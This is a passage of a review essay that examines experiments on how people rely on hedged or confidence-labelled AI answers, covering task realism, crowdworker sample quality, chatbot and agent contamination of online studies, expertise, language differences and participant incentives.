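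For capital cities, hiding the answer seems to matter little. In the early rounds of the calibrated game, where participants could see Marvin's answers, they relied on 94 percent of confident answers and 7 percent of doubtful ones. With the answers hidden, the figures were similar, at 89 percent and just under 10 percent. The games differed in other ways, but this is what one would expect if participants had no idea whether Luganville was the capital of Vanuatu. Obscure questions make the experiment cleaner, but they also make it unlike most conversations, because people usually know something about what they ask.

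A more basic worry is construct validity, meaning whether the hidden-answer game measures reliance. A participant who sees 106 openings in a row, without any answers, will soon notice that the phrase is the only thing worth reading. The task then comes close to asking "How sure does this sound?" *Relying on the Unreliable* partly acknowledges this, saying that participants in the first version were "simply expressing their reliance" on the phrases. The results are good evidence of how people interpret "I'm pretty sure", but much less direct evidence of what they will do with an answer.

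### Questions that nobody asked

Participants in these trivia games didn't need to know the capital of Palau, but people who ask an assistant a question usually have a use for the answer. If they decline it, they still have the problem they started with. Someone whose train leaves in ten minutes may act on "I think it's platform 4" because there is no time to check, while a parent choosing a school may spend an evening checking an answer that sounded certain. In a trivia game, both reactions would look like misreadings of how certain the assistant sounded.

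The researchers tried to make participants care by turning the task into a game, although the points did not affect pay. *Relying on the Unreliable* acknowledges that a gap remains between the game and real use, and that the harms it found will likely differ for people using a real system. Zhou and colleagues also note that *Rel-A.I.* tested only single exchanges with short answers. In a chat, a person who sees "I'm not sure" can ask a follow-up question instead of relying on the answer or looking it up.

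### The defense of a bare task

The designers left these things out on purpose. Bansal and colleagues explain that their set-up "abstracts away human expertise in problem solving" so that they could study how people learn when an AI makes mistakes. The same reasoning applies to wording. When participants in a realistic experiment see a hedge, they may respond to the phrase, to a weak source, or to something they half remember, so an effect of the phrase can easily be missed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, makes the same distinction between controlled experiments, which establish that a cue has an effect, and records of conversations, which show the mixed settings in which people meet it.

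This defense works well for some conclusions. If people with no other information treat "The answer is..." almost exactly like "I'm certain it's...", a developer shouldn't count on users to notice that a plain answer lacks a claim of certainty. The rough order of the phrases probably carries over to other settings too, and that order may be all a developer needs to choose between two ways of expressing doubt. Zhou and colleagues recommend using their test this way, as a check before releasing a new version of a system.

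This defense of trivia doesn't justify generalizing the size of the effects, because removing every other clue gives the wording as much influence as it could ever have. The percentages vary even within trivia. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran the game with bilingual speakers and found an average reliance on confident phrases of about 65 percent, well below the 89 percent in the earlier study.

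Hedges can have a much smaller effect when people see whole answers and can search, as they could in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues. Participants agreed with hedged answers 6 to 14 points less often than with plain ones from the same system. By a rough calculation, the hedges removed 30 to 50 percent of the agreement that seeing the AI's answers had added. In the Marvin game, replacing a plain opening with a doubtful one removed almost 90 percent of reliance.

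## Do the results change when the task is closer to real use?

Like Kim and colleagues' 2024 medical experiment, most other studies that used whole answers and more realistic tasks found smaller effects of hedging than the trivia games did. This compares separate experiments, which also differ in participants, questions and AI systems. A better test would randomly assign people to a simple or a realistic version of the same task and show both groups the same hedges. None of the experiments described below did that.

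A task can also be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. Researchers can copy a real search page but ask only for ratings, or use an odd-looking puzzle but ask people what they would do next. The two largest experiments described here had realistic screens, but participants didn't have to act on the answers.

Buçinca and colleagues' 2020 paper on proxy tasks shows that results can depend on what participants are asked to do. Studies of AI explanations often asked people to guess from an explanation what the AI would decide, whereas in real use people make their own decisions with the AI's help. When Buçinca and colleagues tested explanations both ways, results from the guessing task were a poor guide to results from the decision task. This makes sense because someone who knows that an AI rejects loan applicants with low incomes can guess its next rejection without knowing whether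 the rejection is right. People's ratings of trust and preference were also a poor guide to how well they decided, even when they gave the ratings after the decision task.

People's ratings can also fail to match their performance when they use chatbots. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people each used one of four versions of an AI assistant for two learning tasks. People who used the standard chatbot felt that they understood the material well, but they learned the least.

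### Realistic screens, but only ratings

Li and Aral (2025) ran the biggest search experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*. In March and April 2024, they showed 4,927 people in the United States answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. The nine searches covered subjects such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and how willing they would be to share it with an interested friend.

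One group of 817 people saw answers with colored highlighting. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. On average, this group rated its trust 0.16 points lower and its willingness to share 0.18 points lower than people who saw the same answers without highlighting. Both differences were statistically significant, which is easier to achieve with so many participants, but small on a seven-point scale.

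Li and Aral's experiment can't support their conclusion that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence, because nobody saw green highlighting alone. Participants saw some answers with both colors and others with only orange, and they trusted the orange-only answers 0.34 points less. If each version appeared on about half of the answers, a rough calculation suggests that orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point, while both colors together made almost no difference. The green highlighting may therefore have canceled out most of the orange's effect.

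People in the highlighting group also spent about five seconds less on each page and clicked slightly less. This is weak evidence that warnings made people check less, because the researchers had removed the source links from these answers, which left little to check, and the click count covered the whole page, including the rating questions. The experiment also can't show whether the lower trust was deserved, because it didn't compare how people rated right and wrong statements.

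*When Should I Trust This?* reports a more recent experiment that did vary whether the answer was right. In June 2025, 5,151 people in the United States each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The question concerned snake plant care, a simple physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence with a label, a percentage (85 or 30 percent) or a sentence in the answer.

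Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 3.77 with a high-confidence signal and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. The same participants gave right answers an average of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the signal affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. The researchers found no evidence that either effect depended on the other, so participants would probably have rated a wrong answer with a high-confidence signal about the same as a right answer with a low-confidence one.

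Even with a low-confidence signal, the average rating was above the middle of the scale, but in the first trivia game with Marvin, people relied on doubtful phrases just under 10 percent of the time. One reason is probably that the chatbot users could read a detailed and plausible answer, while the trivia players saw only the opening of one. A rating of 3.62 doesn't show whether people would act on the answer, however. Someone who considers an answer fairly accurate might still call a pharmacist before taking the drug, and the experiment did not measure such behavior.

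After participants gave their ratings, the researchers told them whether the answer had been right. The type of confidence or source indicator then no longer made a significant difference to trust. Trust fell by 0.57 points on average among people who had seen a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. The researchers interpret this as a warning about false confidence. Some of the difference may reflect a higher starting point, since high-confidence signals had led to more favorable initial ratings.

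The researchers had also interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer, so they didn't need to. A percentage that a developer includes to keep users alert could therefore lead some of them to skip checking the answer.

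### Perfect hedges and the model's own

In most of the hedging experiments described so far, researchers decided where the hedges went. A deployed assistant has to decide for itself, without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how much difference this makes in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*.

They used recordings of people solving puzzles with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. A human helper could see a target pattern of four blocks and told the AI which pieces to place, for example "the pink spiral piece". The AI chose from 24 pieces, many of which looked alike, and reported what it had done. The helper couldn't see the AI's board, so a vague report such as "I placed the piece at the top left" didn't reveal when the AI had picked the wrong piece.

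The 210 participants in the study did not work with the AI themselves. They read the recorded conversations from the helper's point of view and said what they would do after each of the AI's messages. They could accept the placement, change it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a clearer instruction. Each person saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
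|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges placed only on errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. Adding a description of the chosen piece lowered acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points and hardly changed acceptance of right ones. The description required no estimate of uncertainty. If the helper had asked for a pink spiral and the AI described a blue one, the mistake was obvious.

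Hedges placed only on errors lowered acceptance of wrong placements by another 21 points, although they covered only about half of the errors. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 59 to 34 percent. With these hedges, people did almost as well as those who could see the board.

For the other set of hedges, the researchers asked the model how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the right one, and added a hedge when its probabilities were spread widely over the pieces. On the errors these hedges caught, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 percent, which was not statistically significant. On the correct placements they wrongly flagged, acceptance fell from 87 to 49 percent. This drop is larger, but it comes from only 13 placements and the researchers didn't test it separately. Across all correct placements, acceptance fell by 18 points, which was also not significant.

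The AI had chosen the right piece in only about 36 percent of these cases. A response counted as correct if the person accepted a right placement or questioned a wrong one. People who saw only descriptions responded correctly about 56 percent of the time. In this experiment, hedging helped only when the hedges were in the right places. Perfectly placed hedges raised the rate of correct responses to about 67 percent, while with the model's own hedges it was about 54 percent.

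False alarms would do more damage with a better AI, because more of its answers are right. If the AI had been right 90 percent of the time and people had accepted placements at the same rates, the model's own hedges would have lowered correct responses from 75 to 59 percent. A better AI would probably hedge less often, so the real loss might be smaller. A false alarm also does more harm when it leads people to undo a correct placement than when they ask the AI to explain it, which takes only a moment.

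### How good was the model's signal?

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges based on a model's own uncertainty can do more harm than good, but their experiment supports this only for a signal that contained almost no information. Of the 42 placements the signal flagged, 29 (69 percent) were wrong, compared with about 64 percent of all placements in the study. Hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well.

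Another result in the paper supports the same conclusion. For a random pair of one right and one wrong placement, the model had more confidence in the right one about 65 percent of the time across all the recorded puzzles. Among the placements chosen for the human study, which came from the earlier and harder part of the task, it did so 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

The experiment therefore comes closer to comparing perfect hedges with random ones than with typical real ones. It shows that results obtained with a perfect signal can't be carried over to a system without one, but not how much a moderately good signal would help. Researchers could test this by giving different groups hedges that are right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time and seeing where the benefit begins.

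The paper also helps explain why the model's signal was so poor. The researchers replayed the puzzles with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, changing one thing at a time. When they made the instructions vaguer, the error rate rose from 0 to 77 percent, and so did the models' stated uncertainty. When they added pieces that looked like the right one, the error rate rose from 19 to 50 percent, but stated uncertainty barely changed. The models often chose one of the look-alikes and expressed almost as much confidence in it as they had in the right piece.

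A hedge based on such a signal can warn people that their request was unclear, but it will often be absent when an assistant confidently confuses two things. This could happen with medicines that have similar names. A trivia game in which every hedge accompanies a wrong answer leaves out these mistakes.

The models also rarely expressed doubt unless the researchers added it. When given the puzzle as an image, GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question after 3.5 percent of instructions, GPT-5 after 16.7 percent and GPT-5.5 after 6.2 percent. They used general hedges less than 1 percent of the time.

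### How much smaller are the effects?

In the puzzle study, perfectly placed hedges reduced acceptance of the errors they marked by about 42 percent. That is roughly half the drop in the Marvin game and within the rough estimate of 30 to 50 percent for the medical experiment.

One would expect this if people give less weight to wording when they have other evidence, such as a description they can compare with the instruction. But the hedges, questions and error rates all differed too, so the figures can't show how much of the change is due to realism.

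People in the puzzle study noticed the hedges. When an error carried a perfectly placed hedge, they rated the AI's apparent confidence 50 points lower on a 100-point scale, but the placement's chance of being right only 17 points lower. Measuring only how sure the AI sounded would have made the hedges look far more powerful than measuring what people would do.

Signals of doubt usually lower trust, perceived accuracy or acceptance in both bare and realistic tasks, though the size of the effect is less consistent than its direction. Whether they improve decisions varies much more. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges raised accuracy, probably because they prompted people to search the web. Poelitz and colleagues describe the experiment's hedges as reducing acceptance without improving accuracy, which is wrong for the first-person ones. In the puzzle study, participants could say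 they would ask the AI to explain or verify a placement, but they never got a reply, so a misplaced hedge couldn't lead them to new information.

### Long answers and limited time

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and most readers won't check them all, so a useful signal has to help them choose what to check. *When Should I Trust This?* cites earlier work in which programmers finished faster when a system highlighted the code they would probably need to edit. It also cites a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

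In the *U-Lens* experiment, eighteen participants each reviewed two long answers from Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on subjects such as a person's life or a historical event. They imagined that they were preparing the material for a teammate. They could make only five checks per answer, such as looking at a Wikipedia page or asking an AI model. At the end they wrote a note about what they had checked and what remained uncertain.

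For one answer, participants saw a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence. For the other, they used U-Lens, which listed the most doubtful passages in order, explained what might be wrong with each and suggested how to check it. The experiment had no group without signals, so it compares two ways of showing uncertainty but doesn't test whether either is better than showing none.

Participants wasted an average of 1.75 of their five checks on correct content with the sentence labels, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29, and independent raters scored their notes for the teammate higher (3.6 against 2.8 out of 5). They judged the checked passages correctly 72.5 percent of the time with U-Lens and 62.5 percent with the labels, but with so few participants this difference was not significant.

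Most of the scores behind U-Lens came from the same estimation method as the labels. That method used signals from the model as it wrote. Unlike the raw uncertainty in the puzzle study, these signals were processed by a statistical model trained on thousands of passages from other answers. A real signal can apparently be useful if developers process it with a model trained on similar material and present it well. But the result may overstate how well the system works, because the researchers chose answers that were neither nearly flawless nor full of errors. They also used GPT-5.4, an AI model, both to label the training passages and to help identify errors in the test answers, so a mistake that GPT-5.4 tended to make could have affected both. One researcher did verify the final list of errors by hand.

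The main risk is that people will stop reading whatever the system leaves unmarked. One participant said of an unmarked sentence with an error that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The paper counts checks wasted on correct content but doesn't report how many errors went unchecked, the figure needed to judge this risk. The puzzle study gives mixed evidence. When the other hedges were perfectly placed, participants accepted 37 percent of unhedged errors, compared with 51 percent for people who saw descriptions alone. When the hedges came from the model, participants accepted slightly more than people who saw descriptions alone (62 against 56 percent). The researchers didn't report tests of either difference.

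### Measuring reliance in an open conversation

In all these experiments, researchers could identify a particular answer, placement or passage and check what the person did with it. But in an ordinary conversation, someone planning a trip might keep the hotel an assistant suggests, ask for a cheaper restaurant, ignore the advice about trains and never say which parts they believed. The agreement rate and the switch fraction both need a single answer to compare with, which a conversation like this doesn't have.

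One solution is to divide a long answer into parts and record what happens to each. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, did this with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Each answer had three paragraphs, one for each part of the decision. In two of each person's three answers, the researchers planted a mistake that broke a stated requirement, such as recommending an installation date two weeks away when the instructions required one within a week.

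Participants could accept the answer unchanged or select the paragraphs they wanted changed and write what they would ask the assistant to do. The researchers also recorded how long participants spent on the answer and whether they opened its sources. They then coded whether each of the 254 written requests identified the planted mistake, asked for a check, expressed a personal preference or did something else.

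When coding responses, Zheng and colleagues didn't treat every request for a change as a rejection of the AI or every acceptance as overreliance, because people can have good reasons to reject good advice. For example, someone who asks for a different hotel may simply prefer another neighborhood, which isn't underreliance. Participants also accepted the faulty paragraph in 24 percent of the cases in which they later said they had noticed the problem.

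The experiment tested clarifying questions, which are often a sensible alternative to hedging when an assistant is unsure what the user wants. Half of the participants answered two such questions before they saw the recommendation. They then accepted 52 percent of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39 percent among those who were asked nothing. They also accepted more of the correct answers (76 against 61 percent) and spent less time reading (55 against 81 seconds). The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they opened sources. The questions seem to have made participants less careful, perhaps because they felt that the assistant had understood them.

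Participants who answered the assistant's questions were more likely to miss mistakes on subjects it had asked about. They accepted 60 percent of faulty answers unchanged when the mistake concerned one of those subjects, compared with 43 percent when it did not. This effect depended on the earlier exchange, so it could not have appeared in an experiment that showed one finished answer at a time.

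Participants still could not converse freely with the assistant. They all sent the same prewritten first message, the researchers had prepared all the paragraphs in advance, and the assistant never replied to the requests for changes. The study therefore shows which mistakes people objected to immediately, but not which would have remained after a longer conversation.

A fuller test would let people work until they had produced something usable, such as a booking, an email or a plan. Researchers could plant a few errors, randomly assign people to see informative hedges, random hedges or none, and count the errors left in the finished work. They would also need to count how much correct advice people rejected, and record searches and follow-up questions. The U-Lens experiment took a step in this direction by having participants write notes for a teammate, which show what somebody else would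 have received.

Open conversation is also harder to study because a hedge can change what a person asks next, and therefore what the assistant answers. After a few turns, people in different groups are reading different text, so comparing their reactions to a later answer isn't a fair test of its wording. Researchers can still compare reactions to the first hedged answer, which everyone sees under the same conditions. They can also compare the finished products, because any difference in how the conversations went after that first answer is part of what the hedge caused.

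## Who takes part, and does it matter?

Most participants in experiments on AI advice are crowdworkers, people recruited and paid through online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used crowdworkers or other lay people, and the average study had about 309 participants. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) say the platforms are popular because they give fast access to large and varied groups. Kim and colleagues collected 656 responses to their medical questions in two weeks, while Fogliato and colleagues' experiment with veterinary radiologists had 19 participants.

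Recruiting participants for convenience is a problem when the task is one they would never normally do. A crowdworker can stand in for someone asking a chatbot about acne treatment, but not for a radiologist reading a scan. About 45 percent of the reviewed studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

### What quality checks do to a sample

Kim and colleagues piloted their experiment on Mechanical Turk with looser entry requirements and found the data too poor to use. The best data came from workers with a "Masters" qualification, which Amazon grants for past performance. Few workers have it, so they planned to recruit only Masters for a week, then drop the requirement if they hadn't reached their target of 432 people. Every participant also needed an approval rating of at least 99 percent and at least 2,000 completed tasks.

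Even with these requirements, the researchers excluded 252 of the 656 responses, or 38 percent. They based exclusions on attention checks, speed checks, open-ended questions and "honeypot" questions designed to catch bots. They had fixed these criteria in advance, which kept them from choosing exclusions that suited their results.

Some filtering is necessary because random clicks don't show how people respond to hedges. But the people who remain don't represent the public. Someone who has completed 2,000 tasks is practiced at reading instructions and spotting trick questions. People who rush through a study may also accept a chatbot's answer without checking it, so removing them probably makes the sample more careful than ordinary users.

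Exclusions can also unbalance the groups, for instance if people who see AI answers finish faster and fail the speed check more often. The medical experiment shows no clear sign of this. Its four final groups had between 92 and 114 people, a spread that chance could easily produce if about equal numbers had started in each.

### Participants who ask a chatbot

A newer problem is that participants may get their answers from a chatbot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for this in a survey about drones and privacy that 250 people in the United States took in July and August 2025. They suspected chatbot use when someone copied survey text and pasted text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted to using AI. One participant pasted an answer containing "Ask ChatGPT", a label from ChatGPT's screen, and deleted the label before submitting.

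In the basic five-minute survey, these checks flagged 8 percent of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7 percent of 49 people on Mechanical Turk. With such small groups, the true rates could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent on Prolific and 70 to 93 percent on Mechanical Turk, but chance can't explain the gap. Some of the Mechanical Turk responses may not have come from separate people, since 41 percent came from closely related internet addresses, compared with none of the Prolific responses.

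Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot. Their checks would wrongly flag some people who wrote their answers in another program and miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's text.

The usual check for speed would not have caught the suspected chatbot users, who took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else (the difference was not significant). They did worse on a comprehension question, which 67 percent of them got right, compared with 91 percent of the others. Chatbots can answer that question easily, so these participants may have used one for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. An open-ended question about whom they would like to have dinner with was more revealing. Of the 46 suspected users, 16 named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the other participants did.

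Countermeasures had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the number flagged fell from 4 in 50 to none, which could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting but estimated that at least 27.5 percent of participants may still have used a chatbot. In addition, 29 percent of the responses were now junk, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

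Other samples from Prolific have looked worse. In a pilot study, Rilla and colleagues found that 45 percent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. That figure is an upper limit, because people also copy text for innocent reasons. In the main study, they blocked copying and pasting and added several bot checks, and 4.7 percent of participants tried to copy or paste.

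These figures all come from written answers, but most reliance experiments ask people to choose between options. A participant who asks a chatbot on their phone and then clicks "Yes" leaves no pasted text. People are also more tempted to give a chatbot a factual question than a question about their opinion of drones. The 8 percent figure from Prolific could therefore be too low for experiments on AI advice.

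Researchers also differ in how they handle suspicious responses. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data this way. Of the 44 who had noticed chatbot use in their own studies, 57 percent excluded such responses, 27 percent kept them with a label, and 25 percent set them aside for separate analysis.

### Agents that take part on their own

AI agents can operate a web browser on their own, so a person could have one complete a whole study. This still seems to be rare. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports on 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. An automated check flagged 11 to 16 percent of responses on Mechanical Turk as coming from agents, and no more than 1 percent on any other platform. Even the flagged responses looked more like those of old-fashioned scripted bots than those of language models.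 Differences between types of platform in the quality of human responses were several times more important.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded this study, built the detection tool, and employs two of the authors, including the lead author, Andrew Gordon. The political scientist Sean Westwood, whose 2025 study found that AI could infiltrate online surveys, declined to collaborate. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and objected that outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't given them access to the tool.

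The objection is serious, since Prolific advertises its participants as "100% human", but there are still reasons to give the result weight. In a test, the detection tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The study also found few agents on Prolific's competitors, which a company trying to promote itself would have less reason to report. Xu and Malkin, who work at a university, found no sign of agents in their data from summer 2025, before such agents were widely available.

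The situation could change quickly, and Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. When Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents in February 2026, a simple request for human answers stopped many of the attempts. Claude and Gemini each refused all 30 times, while Perplexity's agent completed the survey 7 times out of 30. In all 7, it selected the option saying that it could not guarantee it would not use AI.

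### Why a second chatbot does special damage

An answer written by a chatbot spoils one response in an ordinary survey, but in an experiment on reliance it can also distort the baseline, which shows what people would have answered without the AI.

Kim and colleagues let participants look things up anywhere, and the public could use Copilot, the source of the experiment's AI answers. Someone in the no-AI group could have asked Copilot the same question and submitted much the same answer, which the experiment would have counted as agreement without AI. The researchers recorded whether people searched the internet but not whether they used a chatbot outside the experiment, so nobody knows how often this happened. Chatbot use was already common on Mechanical Turk that year. Xu and Malkin cite an estimate by Veniamin Veselovsky and others that 33 to 46 percent of workers there used a language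 model for a summarizing task.

A better chatbot distorts the results in a different way. Suppose an experiment's AI answers a set of yes-or-no questions incorrectly. People without AI would give the same wrong answers 40 percent of the time, and people who see the AI's answers would give them 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that some participants secretly ask a newer chatbot that is always right, and follow its answers.

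| Who asks the other chatbot | No-AI group matches | Group with AI accepts | Apparent effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| 30% of both groups | 28% | 49% | 21 points |
| 30% of the no-AI group, 10% of the other | 28% | 63% | 35 points |

The error can go in either direction. The uneven case in the last row is plausible because people who already have an answer have less reason to look for one. In the medical experiment, people who saw AI answers reported searching the internet far less often than the no-AI group.

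Asking participants for a first answer doesn't solve the problem, because if that answer came from a chatbot, the switch fraction measures whether they preferred one AI to another. The effect of a hedge is also harder to interpret, because "I'm not sure, but" may usefully lead someone to ask a second chatbot, and the resulting gain in accuracy then depends on how good that chatbot is.

Banning other chatbots would make the experiment less like everyday life, where people can use as many as they like. It would be better to record this use, for example with a browser extension like the one in Yazan and colleagues' study, and to ask participants which other AI systems they consulted.

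### Experts and novices

People who know a subject well can judge an answer on its content, so they may use uncertainty expressions differently from people who don't. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams. Some of the players had appeared on national game shows. On bonus questions, each team agreed on a first answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

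The trivia teams gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7 percent of cases and missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to adopt a correct one. The crowdworkers in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel review experiment gave up 28 percent of their correct answers and missed about 70 percent of their opportunities to switch to correct advice. Expertise is only one possible reason for the difference. The trivia players could discuss each answer, they saw two AI systems, and they may have recognized a correct answer when they read it, whereas fake hotel reviews can't be recognized in a comparable way.

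The trivia players paid little attention to the confidence scores, which they cited in 2.2 percent of the decisions where they revised an answer with the AI's help. This was sensible, because decisions based on the scores were right only 52 percent of the time. On one question, one AI system answered carbon with 93 percent confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87 percent. The players relied far more on whether the two systems agreed and on what they already knew.

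Expertise didn't always make people better at using AI. Some strong teams rejected too much good advice, some weak teams accepted too much bad advice, and teams in the middle struck the best balance. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from nine teams.

People's opinion of their own expertise may also matter. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that sometimes withheld its advice, which is about as strong a signal of doubt as an assistant can give. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. One group received advice on every decision, while the other was told that the AI advised selectively and received advice on only some. The researchers withheld advice at random, and the advice was equally good in both groups.

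When the AI sometimes withheld advice, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they did receive, while others tended to accept less. An average over everyone would have hidden both reactions. Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-perceived experts find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgment, and that withholding some of it gives them a rest. Because participants rated their own expertise, the result may not hold for professionals.

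*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a small study of 16 participants with broadly similar results. When the AI's suggestions came without explanations, participants who accepted fewer suggestions tended to be more confident in their decisions. The correlation was strong (−0.67), but it doesn't show what caused what. Confident people may need less help, or people may feel surer of a schedule they mostly made themselves.

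These studies give good reason to doubt that results from crowdworkers apply to professionals. But none of them tested the same hedges on both experts and novices, so they don't show whether a phrase such as "I'm not sure" would affect an expert more or less than a novice.

### The same people in two languages

A sample can also be narrow in language. Rathi and colleagues tested whether people react to uncertainty expressions in French, German and Japanese as they do in English. For each language, they recruited 45 bilingual people on Prolific to compare each person's choices in both languages. Participants played the trivia game with hidden answers, using 30 geography questions in each language, of which 5 had confident openings, 15 moderate, 5 doubtful and 5 plain.

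The researchers had collected the phrases by giving exam questions to GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models and prompting them to express how sure they were. GPT-4o's wording followed differences between languages that linguists had documented. In Japanese, 59 percent of its uncertainty expressions were doubtful, compared with about 4 percent in English.

The bilingual participants took less notice of hedges in Japanese than in English, and they relied more on the Japanese phrases at every level of confidence. The extra hedging in Japanese may therefore not protect users. People relied less on confident phrases in German than in English, and reacted to French phrases about as they did to English ones. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people take less notice of doubtful phrases in a language where such phrases are common. This fits with Zhou and colleagues' finding that people judge a phrase by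 how the agent usually talks.

Part of the difference may come from the phrases. GPT-4o's most common doubtful phrases in Japanese meant roughly "I think it's", while its most common ones in English were "It could be" and "It might be". In the Marvin game, 44 percent of English speakers relied on "I think it's" and only 16 percent on "Maybe it's". If the bilingual game used these common phrases, the Japanese hedges may have expressed less doubt. Separate groups of crowdworkers who reported advanced proficiency had sorted each language's phrases into levels, but they agreed with one another only moderately.

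Rathi and colleagues also calculate an "overreliance risk" by multiplying how often people relied on confident phrases by how often answers with such phrases were wrong:

| Language | Reliance on confident phrases | Confident GPT-4o answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
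| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

Among confident answers, the risk looks about 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. The calculation ignores how often the model gives confident answers, so it can't show which language is riskier overall. The English figure also averages over all the bilingual participants, including the French and German speakers, so the table doesn't compare the same people in two languages.

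The phrases came from 2024 models, and newer models may hedge differently. Even so, the experiment gives developers good reason not to assume that a hedge tested in English will work equally well in translation.

### Are crowdworkers a fair sample of chatbot users?

The main argument for using crowdworkers is that chatbots are made for the general public, which includes crowdworkers. Like most people who ask a chatbot about a drug, they have no medical training. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that found Mechanical Turk data comparable to data from commercial panels, social media and colleges, though they add that its quality has since declined.

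Randomization lets an experiment measure the effect of a hedge among its participants even if they are unusual, because both groups are unusual in the same way. The result carries over to other people as long as the effect doesn't depend on whatever makes the participants different.

Results sometimes depend on who takes part. Wolczynski and colleagues found that people with high and low opinions of their own expertise reacted in opposite ways, and in the bilingual experiment the same people reacted differently when the language changed. Crowdworkers also differ from the public in ways that could affect how they respond to hedging. They do tasks for a living or for extra money, they expect trick questions, and some have a chatbot open in another tab. The medical experiment included only people in the United States, and Kim and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when the symptoms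 are their own.

The defense is therefore strongest for a modest conclusion, such as the claim that first-person hedges make English-speaking adults somewhat less likely to accept an answer to a general question. It is weaker for estimates of the effect's exact size, and it doesn't cover professionals or speakers of other languages.

### Could simulated participants replace people?

Some researchers ask language models to answer as if they were participants, which is cheap and almost instant. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this practice. In the largest comparison it describes, covering 156 published experiments, simulated participants reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. But they produced significant results for up to 83 percent of effects that had not been significant in people, and the effects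 they showed were larger than those in people.

Finding an effect almost everywhere is a serious flaw in a simulation used to study hedges, because researchers often want to know whether a small change in wording has any effect at all. A language model may also already know the answer to a test question, such as the capital of Palau, which makes it a poor substitute for someone who has only the assistant's wording to go on.

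The paper recommends simulations for exploratory work, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing which designs to test on people. Researchers can also combine simulated answers with a smaller human sample and correct statistically for the differences between them. This can make estimates more precise at a lower cost, but the gain may be modest.

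## Does it matter what participants stand to gain or lose?

Crowdworkers take part in studies largely to earn money, so how researchers pay them may affect how carefully they treat an AI's answer. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed pay in 97 papers from before December 2023 on AI-assisted decisions by crowdworkers. Researchers reported a base payment in 83 papers, a bonus in 52, and nothing about pay in 8. Only 12 papers included a discussion of how pay might have affected the results.

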